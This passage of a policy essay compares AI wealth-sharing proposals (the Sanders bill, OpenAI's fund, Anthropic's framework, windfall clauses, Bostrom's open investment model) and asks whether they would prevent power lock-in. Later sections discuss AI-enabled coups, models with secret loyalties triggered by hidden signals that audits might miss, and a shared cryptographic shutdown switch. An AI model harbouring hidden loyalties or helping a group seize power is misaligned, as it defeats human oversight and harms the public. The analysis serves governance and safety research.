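OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April, in a paper on economic policy. AI companies would provide some of the initial money, and the fund would invest in both AI companies and other businesses, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes robot taxes wealth fund four day work week*. This is closer to Norway's approach because the fund could still do well if the profits went to companies that used AI instead of those that built it. The paper also proposed shifting taxes from wages towards capital and automated labour. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that Altman described these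 ideas as a starting point and not a prescription.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that ties government help to unemployment. It covers three situations, in which unemployment reaches 5%, 10% or an unspecified "unprecedented" level (Fortune, 2026). The rate at the time was 4.3%. The early measures include wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when people who lose their jobs have to take lower-paid ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared ownership for the most extreme case, where Anthropic says it is less certain what would work.

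Unemployment is a questionable trigger because workers might keep their jobs but accept much lower wages. Most income could then go to the owners of AI while unemployment stayed below 10%. A windfall clause, on the other hand, would pay nothing if AI destroyed many jobs but no single company became extremely profitable. A policy triggered by either high unemployment or extreme profits would miss fewer cases.

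The Sanders bill overstates Anthropic's position by describing the company as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund. The bill relies on an earlier collection of policy ideas, in which Anthropic noted that the ideas were not necessarily its own views.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, has proposed an AI Horizon Fund to help workers, build infrastructure and limit environmental damage. Faivre and Cen report that contributions from technology companies would fund it. The proposal is closer to a special-purpose levy than to public ownership because the government would receive no shares.

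### After the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by December 2026.

| Proposal | What companies would provide | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half of their shares | Not passed; expires with the current Congress in January |
| Trump administration's talks | Voluntary stakes | No general plan adopted; Nvidia stake under discussion |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Part of the initial money | A company's proposal, not a bill |
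| Anthropic's framework | New taxes or shares if unemployment is unprecedented | A company's proposal, not a bill |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions to a federal fund | Part of the senator's policy roadmap |

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress when he introduced it. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, when Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, Democratic leaders on the tax committees have made taxing AI and data centres a priority. One option is to cut back a rule that lets companies immediately deduct much of the cost of new equipment.

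Most bills need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate, but Congress can pass tax measures with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen consider this a major advantage of taxes over other AI rules. But reconciliation excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so it might allow a tax on AI companies but not the Sanders bill's board seats or forced separations. Trump could also veto any tax until his term ends in January 2029.

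Voluntary stakes may also face more resistance. CBS News reports that some Democrats want to investigate the administration's existing deals, including whether government ownership has influenced permits and regulation.

### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owns AI companies may become reluctant to regulate them. Norway still issues licences for oil and gas projects in the Arctic, despite its progress on environmental policy. Prospect suggests that Altman might consider giving the government 5% of OpenAI a bargain if it protected the company from strict rules.

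A small government stake in every company would change the US government's financial incentives only slightly, because it already takes 21 cents of each additional dollar of taxable corporate profit. A 5% stake would raise its total share to about 25 cents, counting profits that the company kept as well as those it paid out. A 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents.

Political incentives could change more, because if everyone received a yearly cheque, voters would notice when a safety rule reduced it. The Windfall Trust also warns that a government with shares in only one developer might favour it over its rivals. A fund that held the same percentage of every company would avoid this, though it might still protect established companies from newcomers.

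The Sanders bill tries to limit the conflict by making public safety one of the fund's goals and forbidding commissioners to own AI shares. It also bars the commission from coordinating competing companies. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule, because the fund's directors at every company would have the same instructions.

A voluntary deal doesn't remove the conflict, since a company may find it hard to refuse an offer from its regulator. In August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Within days, Intel agreed to give the government a 10% stake, according to CBS News.

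### Takings law and investment

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies could challenge a compulsory purchase of shares on this ground. By Sanders's own estimate, just compensation would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

The bill describes the transfer as an excise tax, meaning a tax on an activity, and courts rarely treat taxes as takings. But this tax would give the government a permanent half share of particular companies, with voting rights, so a court might still treat it as a taking. A cash tax on profits would be much safer legally. Voluntary stakes would avoid the takings problem if companies were really free to refuse.

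Investors would also respond to the tax. In principle, a truly one-time charge on existing companies cannot discourage investments people have already made. But the Windfall Trust points out that investors might expect a government that had taken shares once to do so again, and move their money elsewhere.

The Sanders bill would also discourage new investment directly, because whenever a company later issued shares, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. Suppose private investors put another $100 into a company in exchange for new shares. The government would keep its half of the company, so private shareholders as a group would gain only half of whatever value the investment created. It would have to create more than $200 for them to come out ahead. With a 5% public stake on the same terms, it would need to create only about $105.

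Companies could avoid this problem by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but young developers often have few profits to reinvest and would find large loans expensive. The forced separation would also prevent an AI business from relying on a profitable parent company. American Action Forum expects the bill to slow innovation. Sanders might not see all of that as a drawback, since he wants the public to have the power to slow AI down. But the slowdown would affect medical research and safer systems as well as dangerous ones, and foreign competitors would not have to slow down.

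### Benefits that stop at the border

National taxes and funds mainly benefit one country's residents. The Sanders bill states that AI relies on the knowledge of all humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but its payments would go only to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. OpenAI's fund would also be national. The windfall clause's clearest advantage over these alternatives is that it could benefit people worldwide.

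Other governments could tax AI services bought in their countries, even from American suppliers. A token tax would suit this better than a profits tax, because it is easier to establish where a customer is than where a company earned its profit. But countries that buy little AI would raise little money, and these are often the countries that need it most. The United States might also retaliate with trade restrictions.

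The US government could give away part of its revenue. If Sanders's fund spent a tenth of its yearly payout abroad, it would provide $35 billion, or $35 for each of the world's poorest billion people. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that governments would be so generous, since governments often prefer domestic projects even when foreign ones would do more good for the same money. A government could instead let companies deduct windfall payments to a global distributor from their tax bills, dollar for dollar up to a limit. It would give up some revenue, but companies would have less reason to refuse a windfall clause.

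## Whether sharing profits would prevent lock-in

A windfall clause could distribute AI profits to more countries than a national tax would. But lock-in depends on who holds power and what they want, and money affects both only indirectly.

### How sharing profits could help

A company that gives money away has less to spend on influence, though at the 2020 rates a signatory would keep most of its windfall. The money could do more to prevent lock-in by supporting those who receive it. A company that earned 2% of a $117 trillion world economy would owe about $245 billion. If the distributor spent just 1% of that on journalism, legal aid and independent research, critics of the company would have almost $2.5 billion a year. A regular income would also make people who had lost their jobs less dependent on the company and the government.

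O'Keefe and colleagues also expect payments to calm the transition to advanced AI. They describe the clause as a kind of insurance against becoming unemployable. People who keep their standard of living should be less likely to demand drastic political change. An early promise also lets societies negotiate over the proceeds before some people are much richer and others are resentful. It might reassure people even if no company ever earned a windfall. A calmer transition could make lock-in less likely, because unrest gives a would-be ruler an excuse to claim emergency powers. But nobody has measured this effect, and the promise would reassure people only if they believed it.

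Sharing might also reduce the pressure on countries to race. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone if the US credibly promised to share power and benefits and to respect China's sovereignty. According to the essay, the US should be willing to share because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie.

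Those two options provide the same amount of pie on average, so the argument works only for people who care less about the last fifth than about the rest. Most people probably feel this way about wealth. Bostrom (2025) calculates in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that if one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone now alive could have ten solar systems. But sharing appeals least to the people most likely to want lock-in. A ruler who wanted the whole universe to follow one religion, for example, would lose something with every galaxy given up.

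### Money without control

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their clause would distribute profits from AI but not control over it, and the non-voting shares they recommend would not change that.

Control of a company can be almost completely independent of a share in its profits. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the OpenAI Foundation controls the company's board through special Class N stock, which is separate from the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake. The foundation could therefore presumably give away all its ordinary shares and still choose the directors. A distributor with non-voting shares would have a large income but no votes.

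Recipients might also be unable to defend their income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or let others overthrow the regime. The threat of protest also makes governments listen. AI could replace the soldiers and officers and help a government predict unrest and stop it early. People whose work and cooperation nobody needed would then have little means of keeping the payments coming except the courts, which a company with a windfall might be able to ignore.

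Whole countries could become dependent too. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, which mentions the windfall clause as an example of benefit-sharing, predicts that such sharing will reinforce the global concentration of power because the United States and China lead in AI. A poor country that relied on payments from an American company would have a strong reason not to oppose that company.

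Someone could also take power before earning any profit. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly raise an army, disarm its rivals without bloodshed and seize resources in space, though the essay calls this speculative. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a smaller plot, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and start using it to gain power.

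Neither scenario requires the company to sell anything. Keeping a model off the market would even reduce what a signatory owed.

### What a clause would change on each route

A windfall clause would help most against entrenchment through ownership, because large fortunes grow from reinvested profits. Suppose a company's owners earn 10% a year and reinvest everything, while the world economy grows by 5%. Their wealth doubles relative to the world economy about every 15 years. When profits equal 2% of GWP, the clause takes a tenth of them, so the return falls to 9% and doubling takes about 19 years. When profits reach 20% of GWP, the clause takes about a third of them and doubling takes about 46 years.

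The clause would have to take half of all profits to stop the owners from pulling further ahead in this example. The 2020 formula never quite takes half, because its lower rates always apply to profits below 10% of GWP, so it would slow this kind of entrenchment but not stop it. The clause would achieve more if the distributor invested its income and became a large owner, though the founders would keep their power if the distributor's shares had no votes.

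The clause would do very little to prevent a coup, because it takes only money, and plotters with an AI workforce need loyal systems and weapons more. It could help indirectly by reducing unrest, or by easing the race to build AI if companies pledged much more than the 2020 formula requires. It could also backfire if a chief executive used the donations to buy political support, a version of the worry in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*.

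A windfall clause also would not change the values that a developer trains into its models. A company could give away half its profits and still decide how its models answer moral and political questions. Payments in kind might increase its influence. In the 2020 design for an AI for Good Fund, a signatory could provide AI systems instead of some cash payments, which would bring its models to more people. The body distributing the money could instead pay other groups to build models with different values, but the clause doesn't require this.

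### Checks against coups

Other measures deal with control directly. In their analysis of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI systems that obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the strongest models. Forethought suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and testing whether they do. It also recommends security strict enough to limit what even senior executives can do with a model.

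Auditors checking a model for hidden loyalties would look for signs that it favours a particular person, for example by giving it chances to help that person break the law. They would also need the training data and records of who had changed the model, since a secretly loyal model would behave normally most of the time. The main objection is that no set of tests can prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, because it might act on one only after a signal that the testers can't produce. Audits could still deter plotters, who would have to hide their work from colleagues and outside inspectors for years.

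Governments could also buy military AI from several companies. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of having built in loyalty to the same would-be ruler. With three suppliers, the chance that at least two have done so is 2.8%, but the chance that at least one has is 27%. Using three suppliers instead of one therefore increases the danger if one supplier's systems could carry out a coup alone, and reduces it only if the other suppliers' systems could stop them.

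Shared access to strong models would let legislators, courts and regulators check what the leading developer was doing. Forethought warns that governments may otherwise fall behind because of privacy concerns and slow purchasing rules. One objection is that sharing dangerous models makes misuse more likely, and a model that its developer can't control isn't safe for anyone else to use either. However, overseers could use a model on secure computers without the company releasing it to the public. They would need to control those computers, because otherwise the company could monitor their work or give them a weaker model.

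Countries that don't lead in AI have some bargaining power. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all host essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and factories take years to build. Forethought suggests that democratic allies of the US could strengthen their position by building more chip factories and data centres, but acknowledges that measures like this could worsen an international arms race.

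### Wide ownership with votes

In Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to individuals, funds and governments around the world. The shares carry votes, so unlike the 2020 windfall clause, the model could spread control as well as money. Bostrom describes present arrangements as a partial version of the model. He is not highly confident in the proposal.

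The model is supposed to prevent either the company or its government from gaining too much power. The government could block dangerous products, while the company would have strong legal protection against seizure. Politicians, business leaders and foreign governments that owned shares would have their own reason to defend this balance. Foreign rivals might feel less need to race if they could share in the winner's profits and decisions.

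Bostrom argues that even if rich people owned most of the shares, the realistic alternatives would be less equal. If a fraction f of the world's people own everything in equal shares and everyone else owns nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − f. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so ownership of a project that belonged equally to all Americans would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. Charities and public funds could also buy shares for people too poor to buy their own.

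These figures don't show who would have the votes. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 90% of the shares had one vote each, 9% had ten and 1% had 1,000, the owners of the 1% would have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread votes widely too, but founders often keep them. Open MIC's *Investor Brief* cites a Reuters report that nobody can dismiss Elon Musk as head of SpaceX without his consent, because he controls special shares with ten votes each.

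*Open global investment comparisons and critique* describes another objection, from the computer engineer Wei Dai, that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing existential risk. Bostrom replies that it might be wrong to punish people financially for following the incentives of the time, and that moral criticism is a better response. He would accept taxing them more, but not at rates close to 100%.

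To protect investors, Bostrom wants governments to promise not to nationalise AGI companies or tax them punitively, ideally in laws and treaties. If AI made capital almost the only source of income, those promises could entrench the first owners. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, after which people could reform it with the help of AI advisers. But investors who expected most of their profits after that period would want the promises to outlast it.

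### Commitments that expire

Lawmakers could make entrenchment harder by giving new laws and institutions an end date. Forethought suggests that major ones should lapse after, say, 20 years unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson argued similarly in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. With an end date, a law's supporters must win enough support to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win enough to repeal it. This matters more if AI systems could enforce a permanent law indefinitely.

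Even a law that expires after 20 years could last too long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, the law would remain in force through two centuries' worth of change. Forethought instead proposes that laws expire after a certain amount of computation has taken place.

Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, shows that temporary agreements can work. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and those countries gained influence over time. But giving up some control of a satellite network is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up control of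 superintelligence.

The main objection is that rulers might ignore the end date. If AI systems ran the institution, designers could train them to stop obeying its officials after that date unless an outside body renewed the institution's mandate. This would enforce the end date with the same technology that could make lock-in possible, but it would fail if the officials could retrain the systems before then.

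End dates would also undermine a windfall clause, which is useful only if a promise made now still binds the company decades later. They would make more sense for the power to govern than for promises to pay.

### Rules for claiming space resources

A company or country could use resources in space to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one without attacking anyone. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of it could outgrow everyone else. A windfall clause might collect little from this growth, because energy and materials that a company used for its own expansion would not have to appear as profit.

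Forethought considers bans on owning some space resources, a requirement for international approval before anyone claims them, and less formal norms. One option is a rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments would have to prepare well in advance, because if the space economy then doubled every six months while Earth's stayed the same size, it would overtake Earth's in just over three years.

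A 2025 Forethought essay describes the United States as very permissive towards private companies that extract space resources, and notes that it is unclear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty. It suggests that new laws or treaties include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Such a clause might meet little opposition now, because few officials expect large-scale space settlement within 30 years.

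A country with a large enough lead could break a treaty once nobody could stop it. Countries could best address this by agreeing on the rules early, while each still has reason to fear that another will get ahead. Large construction projects in space would also be easier to detect than a secret improvement in AI software, so other countries would have some warning. But delaying claims doesn't settle who should eventually get the resources. Without any rules, the first to seize them would probably keep them, but an equal division among everyone now alive would leave out future generations and perhaps digital minds.

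### The long reflection and the danger of a guardian

*What We Owe the Future* makes the most ambitious of these proposals, a "long reflection" of centuries of debate before any irreversible choice. MacAskill now suggests that the country leading in AI start by pausing development for a month, which it could perhaps do without losing its lead, and then decide whether it needs longer. Leaders would have more information and better AI advice each time they considered an extension.

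If the first pause lasted a month and each extension lasted twice as long as the pause before it, ten extensions would bring the total to about 170 years. But if leaders had a 90% chance of agreeing to each extension, they would have only a 35% chance of agreeing to all ten. At 99%, the chance would be about 90%.

Jacob Watts, commenting on the proposal, sees no clear reason why short periods of reflection should lead to longer ones, since the participants' aims would change as they deliberated. Another commenter, OscarD, warns that people who favour rapid progress could see a one-month pause as a slippery slope, so advertising possible extensions might make the first month harder to achieve. MacAskill stresses that the process need not take centuries, and might take only months if people were willing to rely on AI advisers.

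Any pause needs someone to enforce it. Robin Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that a power strong enough to protect a long reflection could itself cause lock-in. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends an international project with a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI, which would also prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship and avoid locking in major decisions where possible. But if a small group took over the project, no rival would have AGI to resist them with.

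Forethought proposes dividing the power. A leading country could spread it among several companies and protect against takeover by any of them, a coalition of democracies could balance it among its members, or the whole world could take part.

Bostrom describes a technical way to share power between countries, which would let them jointly stop an AI but not give it orders. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the AI's data centres, which would stop working if they received too few. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could shut the system down by staying silent, but no country could do so alone.

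A shared veto answers Hanson's objection better than a benevolent central authority would, because a veto can block an irreversible decision but can't impose one. The veto could also block good decisions, and it would protect the world only as long as nobody could build powerful data centres without the switch.
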